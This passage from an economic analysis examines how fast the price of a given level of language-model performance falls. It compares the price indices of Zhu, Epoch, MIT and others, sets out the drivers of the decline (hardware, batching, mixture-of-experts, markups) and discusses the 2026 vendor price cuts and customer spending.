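The matched-model index does not change, because P and Q cost the same as before. The lowest price for an ability of 2 has fallen 75%, from $4 to $1. A hedonic regression on these five prices gives a fall of about 33%. R lowers this estimate, but the regression gives equal weight to Q, which is still on sale at $4, even if every customer has switched to R.

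### Zhu's price indices

Zhu, at the University of Oxford, calculated both kinds of index for January 2025 to July 2026 and gave the results in log points. A fall of x log points multiplies the price by e^(−x), so small values are close to percentages (0.07 log points is 7%) but large ones are not (0.51 is 40%). Epoch's 13-fold annual decline is 2.56 log points.

To compare models that took different tests, Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one estimate of ability for each of 782 models. The formula comes from educational testing:

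logit(score) = a × (ability − difficulty) + error

Here a measures how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The hedonic regression then relates list prices to these estimates:

ln(price) = α + β × ability + δ(month)

The slope β measures how steeply prices rise with ability, and the monthly changes in δ form the index. Zhu repeated the regression for successive 13-month periods so that β could change.

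The matched-model index fell by 0.07 log points per year. The quality-adjusted index fell by 0.51 log points per year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40% per year. The matched-model index therefore missed 86% of the decline. This matters for official statistics because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models, without hedonic adjustment, for software in the consumer price index.

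The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 log points per year, but the quality-adjusted index fell because the models improved. Their average ability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months, and Zhu used regressions to value that gain at 0.58 log points per year. Subtracting 0.58 from 0.07 gives the index's change of −0.51 log points per year.

The decline came in steps as new models arrived. Half of it came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

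These figures come from a revision in November 2026. The first version, published in August, gave 0.10 log points for matched models and 0.73 (about 52%) for the quality-adjusted index. It also included prices for August 2026, which Zhu had taken from live web pages instead of archived ones. The two sources listed different products, and 286 of the 295 listings in July were missing in August. Among the 203 models priced in both months, the median price change was zero. Zhu concluded that the apparent fall in August reflected the change of source, and ended the series in July.

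### Why the quality-adjusted index falls so slowly

A fall of 0.51 log points means prices drop by a factor of 1.7 per year, far less than the MIT and Epoch estimates. One reason is that Zhu's index gives every listing the same weight. Old models stay on sale at their old prices, as Q does in the invented market, and this slows the index's fall even if hardly anyone buys them.

Zhu could test the effect of weighting only on 56 models whose 2025 use OpenRouter recorded. A quality-adjusted price index that weighted these models equally fell by 1.94 log points per year, a factor of 7. Weighting them by the tokens customers used raised the annual decline to 3.07 log points, a factor of 22. The intervals are wide, and customers of one marketplace may not be typical, but the result suggests that weighting by what buyers actually use could close much of the gap with Epoch's estimates.

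Another reason the rates differ is that Zhu's index tracks the price of tokens rather than the cost of an answer. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gives an example from FrontierMath. To score about 27%, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used only about 5 million that December. The cost of reaching that score fell roughly threefold, or by a factor of about 5 per year. Since GPT-5.2 used 8.6 times fewer tokens, each of its tokens must have cost about three times as much, so an index of token prices at that score would have risen.

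Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task. In August this price appeared to have stopped falling, but Zhu withdrew that result in the revision. The token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. One version of the per-task index rises by 0.79 log points per year and another falls by 0.48, and all the intervals include zero.

### How suspect benchmarks change the index

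Ten of Zhu's benchmarks link older models to newer ones on the ability scale. Zhu checked for signs of contamination by testing whether models released in different years scored differently on a benchmark despite having the same estimated ability. Six of the nine benchmarks with enough data showed this difference, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

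Removing the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. The price index changed much more. By how much depends on how Zhu handled the error in the ability estimates:

| Treatment of error | All ten benchmarks | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the plausible range of each estimate | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Imprecise estimates moved towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 |
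| Estimates taken as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The rates are price declines in log points per year. Removing the benchmarks lowers the rate by 0.40 in the second row and 0.51 in the third. The August version gave a single figure of 0.49. The first row uses the method Zhu had chosen in advance. There, the rate drops by only 0.17, and the interval for that change includes zero. That method tends to understate the link between ability and price, which also reduces the effect of removing benchmarks. Zhu does not know which method is right for these data.

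An index can change this much while the ranking stays the same because it depends on the distances between models. Suppose model P costs $1 and model Q costs $4. If Q is one unit better than P, each extra unit of ability multiplies the price by four. If a revised scale puts Q two units ahead, the order is the same, but each unit only doubles the price. Suppose a new model also costs $4 and is one unit better than Q on both scales. Its price is 75% below the $16 expected on the first scale, but only 50% below the $8 expected on the second.

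This is roughly what happened in Zhu's data. If we treat the estimates as exact, removing the six benchmarks cut the typical value of β from 1.00 to 0.48 but hardly changed the average gain in ability, so the same gain counted for about half as much.

Epoch's method does not use a slope like β, so these numbers do not apply to it directly. But both of Epoch's analyses and the MIT study rely on GPQA Diamond, one of the six, so contamination could inflate their rates too.

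### Coding tests and market tiers

The fastest declines outside Epoch's 2025 analysis come from coding. WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and revises it after feedback. From mid-2023 to August 2025, the cost of reaching a given accuracy on it halved about every two months, or fell 65-fold per year. Matching GPT-4's score cost about $0.60 per task in June 2023 and $0.0014 two years later, a 430-fold fall. The rates in Epoch's 2026 report imply a similar fall for a newly reached level, 350-fold over two years.

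The halving time depends heavily on how the line is fitted. Ordinary least squares, the method Epoch used in 2025, assumes all the scatter is in the costs. The reverse method assumes it is all in the dates, and a compromise between the two allows for scatter in both costs and dates.

| Fitting method | WeirdML halving time | Factor per year | Aider Polyglot halving time | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
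| Scatter in costs | 2.37 months | 33 | 2.43 months | 31 |
| Scatter in both | 1.99 months | 65 | 1.41 months | 370 |
| Scatter in dates | 1.67 months | 150 | 1.03 months | 3,200 |

Aider Polyglot is a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. Its data cover only about a year and lack many small, cheap models, which helps explain why the results differ so much. The first row is the fairest comparison with the other studies, and in that row both benchmarks show prices falling by a factor of a little over 30 per year. The WeirdML estimate uses mid-2025 prices for open-weight models, even those released earlier, which may make some price falls appear earlier than they happened.

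At the other extreme, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models, 1.55 years for mid-tier models and 3.59 years for flagships. These estimates are equivalent to prices falling by factors of 1.9, 1.6 and 1.2 per year. The fitted trend for flagships explains only 3% of the variation in their prices, so their estimated rate means little.

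Du used 60 input prices and sorted models into tiers by price and market position, without holding quality constant. The resulting half-lives measure how fast prices fall within each tier, not how fast a given ability gets cheaper. An economy model from 2026 may be far better than a flagship from 2023, but the half-lives don't account for that improvement. Sorting by price also hides declines, because a model that offers flagship quality for 10 cents counts as an economy model.

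### Definitions and real disagreements

The table sets the estimates side by side, with every rate converted to a factor per year.

| Estimate | What is priced | What is held constant | Which models count | Period | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | A million tokens | Score on one benchmark | The cheapest, without reasoning models | Nov 2021 to Feb 2025 | 9 to 900, median 50 |
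| Roodman | One question | Score on one benchmark | The cheapest, at any reasoning budget | 2023 to mid-2026 | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | One run of a benchmark | Score on one benchmark | Cost-efficient models | Apr 2024 to Nov 2025 | 5 to 12 |
| WeirdML | One coding task | Accuracy | The cheapest | Mid-2023 to Aug 2025 | 33 to 150 |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | A million tokens | Ability across many benchmarks | All listings, equally weighted | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | 1.7 |
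| Zhu, lowest price | A million tokens | A minimum ability | The cheapest | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| Zhu, matched-model | A million tokens | The model itself | Listings priced in consecutive months | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | 1.07 |
| Du | A million input tokens | Market tier | 60 selected prices | 2020 to 2026 | 1.2 to 1.9 |

Several of these rates differ because the studies define them differently. Zhu's matched-model index and Epoch's 13-fold rate can both be right, because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model but often release a better one. Du's rates don't conflict with the others, because they do not hold quality constant. The averages also depend on how many new or high levels of performance each study includes.

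The MIT study and Epoch's 2026 report agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. Both count tokens and follow cost-efficient models. The MIT interval for mathematics, 5.3 to 25.9, contains Epoch's mathematics rates of 16 to 19. The MIT interval for GPQA Diamond ends at 11.5, just below Epoch's overall average of 13. Epoch's data also continue into mid-2026, when the cost of reaching some scores fell sharply.

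The gap between Zhu's lowest-price series and the other studies is harder to explain. Like Epoch, Zhu followed the cheapest model above a fixed level. The lowest price fell by a factor of 1.6 per year for models above the median ability of January 2025, and by 2.3 for those in the top quarter. Fewer tokens per answer could account for some of the gap, and so could Zhu's broader measure of ability, because a small model can match a large one on GPQA Diamond without matching it across many tests. If the broader measure is the main reason, studies based on single benchmarks overstate how quickly a cheap model can replace an expensive one in general use.

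The estimates also differ for 2026. At 13-fold per year, prices would fall by about 78% in seven months, but Zhu's quality-adjusted index was flat from January to July, and its interval includes a fall of at most 17%. Timing may explain part of the difference, because GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in Roodman and Bye's main example, came out at the end of Zhu's period. Zhu's per-task data can't resolve the disagreement because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier. Resolving it would require token counts measured every month, as Zhu recommends, for the models that set the lowest costs.

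## Why a given level of performance gets cheaper

In its 2025 analysis, Epoch AI named several possible causes of falling prices but did not estimate how much each contributed. A simple identity shows where they act:

price per task = calculations per task × cost per calculation × markup

Better models reach the same score with fewer calculations, better chips and software make each calculation cheaper, and competition lowers the markup (the price divided by the vendor's cost of serving the request).

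### Fewer calculations per token

For each token, a language model performs one multiplication and one addition with each parameter it uses, plus some calculations to relate the token to earlier text. A model with a tenth of the parameters therefore needs roughly a tenth of the calculations.

A small model can get a good score if it is trained for longer. Training computation grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so training 7 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about as much computation as training 70 billion parameters on 1 trillion. The small model may score a little lower, but each token it generates costs about a tenth as much. If a developer expects heavy use, the savings on later requests can justify a lot of extra training.

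Another way is distillation, in which developers train a small model, the student, to reproduce answers generated by a large model, the teacher. The student can reach scores that it would not have reached by training on ordinary text alone. Distillation requires a teacher that already has the ability, so it could help explain why prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues suggest it as one possible reason for the faster declines they found at higher scores. However, a student may learn the skills a test measures without the teacher's broader knowledge.

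A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and saves calculations by using a router to send each token to only a few of them. Jianyuh's blog post *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters and 256 experts. If a router picks 8 of 256 experts, the model does about 3% of the expert calculations it would do if it used them all. The vendor still has to keep every expert in memory.

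Among the open-weight models that Gundlach and colleagues compared on GPQA Diamond, mixture-of-experts models were often the most cost-efficient at higher scores. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were cheaper at the lowest scores and stopped improving at about 60%. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

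### Cheaper chips

Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% per year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch divided the combined performance of all the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, after adjusting for inflation. New chips cost more, but performance has risen much faster than price. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

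If vendors passed on all of this gain and nothing else changed, prices would fall by a factor of about 1.5 per year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a sixth of the 13-fold annual decline in Epoch's 2026 study.

The timing also suggests that chips played a small part in the early declines. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on GPQA Diamond fell 30-fold between November 2023 and March 2024, from $15 to $0.50. Chip performance per dollar grew by only 6% per year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Smaller models and lower markups are more likely explanations for the early price drop.

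Epoch's figure covers the purchase price of the chips and their theoretical peak performance. It leaves out the rest of the server, and real workloads rarely reach the peak. The prices also include Nvidia's relatively high profit. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 in Epoch's data, partly because Epoch values Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners.

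### Fuller use of each chip

A model produces its output one token at a time, so the chips must read its parameters from memory for every token. Reading them for a single customer wastes most of the chips' capacity. Vendors therefore use batching, generating tokens for many customers with each read.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576 terabytes per second. Generating 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 readings, or about 0.868 seconds. Each customer adds about 0.0005 seconds for reading the stored results of their own conversation. With B customers, each sending 8,000 tokens and receiving 1,000,

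tokens per second = 1,000 × B / (0.868 + 0.0005 × B)

The formula gives the following results.

| Customers served at once | Output tokens per second | Cost per token compared with a full batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 580 times |
| 10 | 11,500 | 58 times |
| 100 | 109,000 | 6 times |
| 870 | 668,000 | 1 |

Beyond about 870 customers, the chips have no spare computing capacity, and a larger batch only slows everyone down. That threshold comes from an idealised calculation. After calibrating the calculation against 111 real runs of a similar LLM, Epoch estimated the rack's output at about 400,000 tokens per second.

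Measured results show the same trade-off. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites tests that the industry group MLCommons published in November. A newer Nvidia rack generated 48,929 tokens per second when serving 1,536 simultaneous requests, and the same type of system generated 804 when serving five. The larger batch produced 61 times as many tokens per second, but each user received 32 per second instead of 161. Vendors can charge extra for speed. For example, OpenAI's Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price.

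Batching favours vendors with many customers. In Epoch's example, a company that can fill only 100 places on a rack pays about six times as much per token as one that fills 870.

Lower numerical precision means rounding each parameter so that it can be stored in fewer bits. At 16 bits per parameter instead of 4, Kimi K2.6 would occupy 2,000 gigabytes and take four times as long to read. Heavy rounding can change a model's answers, however. Epoch's figure for chip performance per dollar weights each operation by its number of bits, so it excludes the saving from lower precision.

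In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Epoch estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Better software can greatly improve the performance of chips a vendor already owns. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that Nvidia improved its results on one benchmark 2.7-fold through software alone.

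### Memory and the links between chips

Raw calculating speed has become a poorer guide to what a chip can do for customers. According to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), agents now dominate inference traffic, and more than 95% of what they send back to the model is text it has already processed. Caching saves most of the calculations, but the chips must still hold the stored results in memory and read them for every new token. In Epoch's example, the stored results take up 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens of input, so they would take up about 4.5 gigabytes for an agent with 128,000 tokens.

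Links between chips matter most for mixture-of-experts models, whose experts are on different chips. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* explains that any delay in sending data between chips leaves expensive processors idle.

Epoch's Inference Performance Index, published on 9 November 2026, compares chips on memory and communication as well as calculating speed, and expresses the result in GB300 equivalents (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that inference can improve much more than raw speed suggests.

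In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that capacity for serving agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of the growth in both totals comes from companies buying more chips, but the ratio between them implies that each unit of raw computing capacity could serve about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

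Multiplying 1.8 by the 49% annual gain in performance per dollar suggests that a dollar of hardware buys about 2.6 times as much agent capacity each year. This figure is rough, because the two estimates cover different periods and Epoch has not combined them. If it is about right, hardware contributes much more to falling prices than its raw speed implies, at least for agents.

### MIT's decomposition

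Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to estimate how much algorithms, hardware and competition each contributed to the price decline. They assume that competition among hosts keeps the prices of open-weight models close to the cost of serving them, so a fall in those prices reflects a fall in that cost.

The researchers first estimated how fast prices fell for cost-efficient open-weight models at a fixed score. They then divided this rate by 1.43 to remove the effect of falling hardware costs. That factor comes from an older Epoch estimate that the cost of a given amount of hardware performance falls 30% a year (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43). They attribute the rest of the price decline to algorithms. To estimate the effect of competition, they divided the rate for closed models by the rate for open ones.

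| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Price decline, all cost-efficient models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Price decline, open-weight models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithms (open-weight ÷ hardware) | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition (all models ÷ open-weight) | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The last row is calculated from their published rates, which cover closed and open models together instead of closed models alone, so it probably understates the gap between the two. Even so, competition looks minor on the science test and nearly as important as algorithms on the mathematics test.

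The estimate that algorithms become about 3 times more efficient per year is very uncertain. Its 90% intervals run from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 on the mathematics test. It also depends on counting only cost-efficient models. For all open-weight models, the price on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 1.2 per year. Dividing that by 1.43 to account for hardware leaves 0.85, which would mean that algorithms had become less efficient.

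Gundlach and colleagues say that their estimate resembles one by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who found that energy efficiency improved 3.1-fold after controlling for hardware. But that improvement took two years, from 2023 to 2025, so it amounts to about 1.8-fold per year, well below 3-fold.

"Algorithms" is a broad label for the part of the price decline that hardware prices do not explain. Gundlach and colleagues include better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs in it. The label also covers fuller batches, lower precision and any gain in scores from training on test questions.

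### Testing the assumptions

The decomposition assumes that hosts' markups stay constant. If hosts instead charged twice their costs at the start of a year and 1.3 times their costs at the end, lower markups alone would cut prices by a factor of about 1.5, and the factor due to algorithms would fall from 3.2 to about 2.1.

Markups may not have been constant. MIRI found that hosts' prices for the same model can differ tenfold, which would be surprising if they all priced just above similar costs. Gundlach and colleagues used the lowest price on the market, which is the most likely to be a promotion. They removed prices of zero for that reason, but a promotional price just above zero would remain in the data.

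The gap between closed and open models may also not be due to competition. Closed developers could have improved their efficiency faster than open ones, and the decomposition would count that as competition. The best evidence that competition mattered is that prices of closed models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond dropped suddenly, while prices of open-weight models in that range did not. A technical advance could also have caused the drop, but only if open developers had missed it.

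Open-weight models are a reasonable guide to technical progress if they stay close behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the lag at four months since January 2026. Open-weight models are less informative about the highest scores, which only closed models had reached in the MIT data.

The method also treats the causes as separate factors that multiply, but some depend on each other. A mixture-of-experts model needs fast links between chips, and 4-bit parameters save more on chips built for 4-bit arithmetic. Suppose new chips alone would cut costs by a factor of 1.5, a new design alone by 2, and the two together by 4. If we credit the chips with 1.5, the design gets the remaining factor of about 2.7. If we credit the design with 2, the chips get 2 as well. Both splits are valid, so the extra gain from combining them can't be assigned to either one alone.

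The estimated contribution of algorithms also depends on the hardware figure used. With Epoch's current estimate that hardware performance per dollar improves by 49% per year, algorithms contribute a factor of about 3.1 per year. But performance per dollar roughly doubled each year during most of the period that the MIT data cover, and using that rate lowers the factor to 2.3. Hosts also run older chips, so they would not have received the full benefit of new ones at once.

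### The price cuts of 2026

Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model, but on 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. The cut came three weeks after the model's introduction, while such cuts often take months, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). More price cuts followed. The table below, based on a timeline in Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026), gives prices in dollars per million tokens for input, output and cached input.

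| Date | Model | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 / 6 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 1.20 / 0.02 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, for three months | 5 / 30 / 0.50 | 4 / 20 / 0.40 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1, replacing Fable 5 | 10 / 50 / 1 | 10 / 50 / 0.25 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 / 20 / 0.40 | 2 / 10 / 0.20 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, replacing Opus 5 | 5 / 25 / 0.50 | 4 / 20 / 0.20 |
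| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol, replacing GPT-6 Sol | 2 / 10 / 0.20 | 2 / 10 / 0.10 |

OpenAI attributed its July price cuts to efficiency. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the software that runs the models, which helped cut serving costs by 20%. Sol's experiments also made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's engineers, who say Sol did this by finding calculations that the chips could do in advance, skip or run in parallel.

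These gains are too small to explain an 80% cut. If both applied fully to Luna and did not overlap, they would lower its serving cost by about 30%. OpenAI would then break even or better at the new price only if its serving cost before the gains was at most 29% of the original price. That is a gross margin (the share of the price left after serving costs) of at least 71% at launch. Otherwise, OpenAI either found larger savings that it did not quantify or now sells Luna below cost.

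The cuts also varied within one family of models. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and the mid-range Terra by 20%, and left Sol's unchanged. General improvements in serving would have lowered the cost of all three. The largest cut came where rivals were cheapest. DeepSeek had been selling its V4 Flash model since April at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. Woolf points out that Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* also mentions that Microsoft was promoting its own models as cheaper alternatives to OpenAI's.

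Amazon's cloud service cut its prices for Luna and Terra on the same day as OpenAI and by the same percentages. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) describes the cuts as in line with OpenAI's. This suggests that Amazon's resale prices follow OpenAI's commercial decisions more closely than Amazon's costs.

The case for efficiency is stronger for Opus 5.5, because Anthropic said the model needs less computing power to serve than Opus 5 and that the price reflects this. But Opus 5.5 launched on the same day as GPT-6 Sol, and Woolf reads the sequence of cuts as tit-for-tat between the two companies. Efficiency and competition can both contribute, since a company under pressure to match a rival's price can better afford to do so when its own costs fall.

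Luna's price cut affects OpenAI's own measure of progress as much as it affects Epoch's 725-fold example. OpenAI estimates that Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task, a 17-fold decline. At Luna's original price, the cost would have been about 30%, a 3-fold decline.

Blended prices can also fail to reflect a large price cut. Fable 5.1 costs the same as Fable 5 for new input and output, so Epoch's 2025 formula gives a blended price of $20 for both. But the price of cached input, which makes up most of what agents send, fell by 75%. Woolf estimates that this lowers the cost of using the model by 70% to 75%, on the basis that cached input accounts for 96% to 99% of spending, but those percentages look more like shares of tokens. If an agent's tokens were 96% cached input, 3% new input and 1% output, its bill would fall by about 41%.

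### Are vendors selling below cost?

If AI companies sell tokens at a loss and cover the difference with investors' money, today's prices may not last. Checking whether they do requires knowing how much each model costs to serve, which vendors do not publish.

Epoch has not published an estimate of the chip cost of running Kimi K2.6, but its hardware figures allow a rough one. They imply that the 72 chips in a GB200 rack cost about $2.7 million, or about 2 cents per second over four years of constant use. At 400,000 output tokens per second, the chips cost about 5 cents per million output tokens, including processing 8 million input tokens. A customer would pay $2.80 for the same work at Luna's reduced prices.

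The true cost is higher, because this estimate leaves out electricity, buildings, networking, staff and idle time. The rack in the MLCommons tests also generated only about an eighth as many tokens per second, despite its newer hardware. If output were an eighth as high and the other costs tripled the total, the work would cost about $1.30. This shows that a price this low need not be a subsidy, though not that OpenAI makes a profit on Luna, which may be larger or smaller than Kimi K2.6.

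Company accounts do not settle the question. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing and infrastructure is growing 4-fold per year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. It reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that total does not separate training from serving. Suppose a company earns $10 billion and spends $10 billion on computing. If serving accounts for $4 billion, the company sells tokens for 2.5 times what they cost to serve, but still makes a loss because of training and salaries. If serving accounts for $9 billion, its margin on tokens is only 10%.

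The first of those companies earns enough to cover the cost of serving its existing models but not the cost of developing new ones, so whether it subsidises its customers depends on which costs are counted. If investors withdrew, it could keep selling its existing models at current prices, but it would have to charge more or spend less to develop new ones. Losses of this kind are therefore more likely to slow future price declines than to reverse past ones.

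Subsidies are also unlikely to explain most of the long-term decline. The price of GPT-4-level performance on GPQA Diamond fell 313-fold in 21 months. Even if vendors had gone from charging three times their costs to charging a third of them, that would explain only a 9-fold drop, and costs would still have fallen about 35-fold. A change in markup could, however, explain all of a single cut such as Luna's.

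Markups can also rise. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold per year, while the world's capacity to generate them was growing only 3.4-fold. It expected a shortage to push up the price of the most capable models, but OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices over the next four months. Efficiency may have improved fast enough to prevent a shortage, or competition may have kept vendors from raising prices in response to one. List prices alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

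## What buyers pay: cheaper old abilities, costly new ones

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading AI developers' revenues have recently grown about fivefold per year. Roodman found that the cost of a fixed level of performance fell 13-fold per year over roughly the same period. Customers are therefore spending far more in total, even though the same performance keeps getting cheaper.

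### Three ways a bill can grow

A customer's bill is the product of three quantities:

bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

Suppose a law firm uses a model to check 10,000 contracts a month. Each contract takes 10,000 tokens at $13 per million, so the firm pays $1,300 a month. A year later, another model does the same work equally well for $1 per million tokens. The firm could switch and pay $100 a month. Instead it chooses the best new model, which costs $10 per million tokens and reasons at length before answering. The results are good enough that the firm starts checking its leases and emails too.

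| | Documents | Tokens per document | Price per million tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 10,000 | $13 | $1,300 |
| Second year, same quality | 10,000 | 10,000 | $1 | $100 |
| With the best new model's price | 10,000 | 10,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| With its longer reasoning | 10,000 | 50,000 | $10 | $5,000 |
| With more documents | 40,000 | 50,000 | $10 | $20,000 |

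Moving to the newer model multiplies the bill by 10, longer reasoning by 5 and extra documents by 4. Together they would raise it 200-fold, but the price has fallen 13-fold, so the firm pays about 15 times as much as in the first year.

Checking more documents would not by itself have raised the bill. With the cheap model, checking 40,000 documents would cost $400, less than a third of the original bill. When a price falls 13-fold, spending rises only if the customer buys more than 13 times as much. Economists call this outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

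### What customers spend

In the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Elliot Stewart put annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Six leading Chinese developers together earned about $11 billion.

Revenue is only an indirect measure of what each customer pays, because it includes subscriptions as well as metered tokens and grows with new customers even if nobody's bill goes up. According to the same issue, near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, so new and more frequent users account for part of the growth.

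Comparing revenue with token use gives a rough idea of how far customers have moved to more expensive models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold per year. If revenue grew fivefold while token use grew 10-fold, average revenue per token halved, a much smaller decline than the 13-fold fall in the cost of a fixed level of performance. The two growth figures come from different estimates and don't cover exactly the same companies, but the smaller decline is what one would expect if many customers spend their savings on better models.

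The cost per task at a fixed level of ability is also falling steeply. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, reports that a given level of ability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier, and that the decline is accelerating. It uses the cost per task that Artificial Analysis records when it runs its tests. A 30-fold annual decline is equivalent to 57% per quarter, between Epoch's rates for a newly reached level (66%) and a two-year-old one (32%). Less than three weeks before the post, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, which may explain some of the acceleration. CatalystNeuro nevertheless expects cheaper intelligence to lead customers to spend more on it.

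Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, forecasts that the inference cost of even a single agentic workflow will increase more than fivefold through 2028, roughly doubling every year. An agentic workflow is a job that an AI agent carries out in many steps. A workflow that stayed the same would get cheaper, so the forecast makes sense only if companies give agents longer jobs or keep moving them to better models. Past data cannot yet confirm this. Zhu reported in August 2026 that the price per completed task had stopped falling, but withdrew that result in the November revision.

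### The rising cost of the best model

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured how costs change for a buyer who always wants the highest score. For each of their three benchmarks, they calculated the cost of running the whole benchmark with the best model available at each date. That cost rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, depending on the benchmark.

The cost of a record score can rise even while tokens get cheaper. In the paper's illustration, the price of inference falls 10-fold, but improving the score by one percentage point takes 100 times as much inference, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. The most extreme real case in the paper is ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort.

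The range of 3 to 18 is rough because only seven models set records on GPQA Diamond during the study, and only five did on each of the other benchmarks. The data also end in November 2025, before the price cuts of 2026, when OpenAI released some new flagship models at lower token prices than the ones they replaced.

Growth this fast also can't last long. A task that costs $1 today would cost $27 in three years if its price grew 3-fold a year, and more than $5,800 if it grew 18-fold a year. For most work, customers would hire a person long before paying $5,800.

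Rising costs already affect people who test models. Running SWE-bench Verified costs thousands of dollars with some models, and one research team spent $5,000 testing GPT-4 on long documents. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such costs make independent evaluation too expensive for small academic groups and leave it to private companies that publish only part of their data. Developers face a similar expense because training a reasoning model involves generating huge numbers of attempted answers. If each attempt costs more, experiments become slower and more expensive.

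### How much progress came with higher spending?

If the best models cost more each year, some of their improvement may come from spending more on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much by fitting two regressions to the same models. The first relates a model's score to its date:

logit(score) = α + β × t

The second adds the cost of running the benchmark:

logit(score) = α + β′ × t + γ × log(cost)

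The logit is the same transformation as in their price regressions. The coefficient β measures how fast scores rise each year without holding cost constant, while β′, in the second equation, measures how fast they rise among models that cost the same to run. If β′ is much smaller than β, much of the improvement accompanied higher spending.

The table gives the results for cost-efficient models. The last column is calculated from the two coefficients.

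| Benchmark | Prices in sample | β, cost ignored | β′, cost held constant | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
| Mock AIME | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |

On GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant cuts the rate of improvement by about half. If a model scores 50%, its successor a year later would score 79% without holding cost constant (a coefficient of 1.30) and 66% with cost held constant (0.68). Holding cost constant made much less difference in programming and mathematics.

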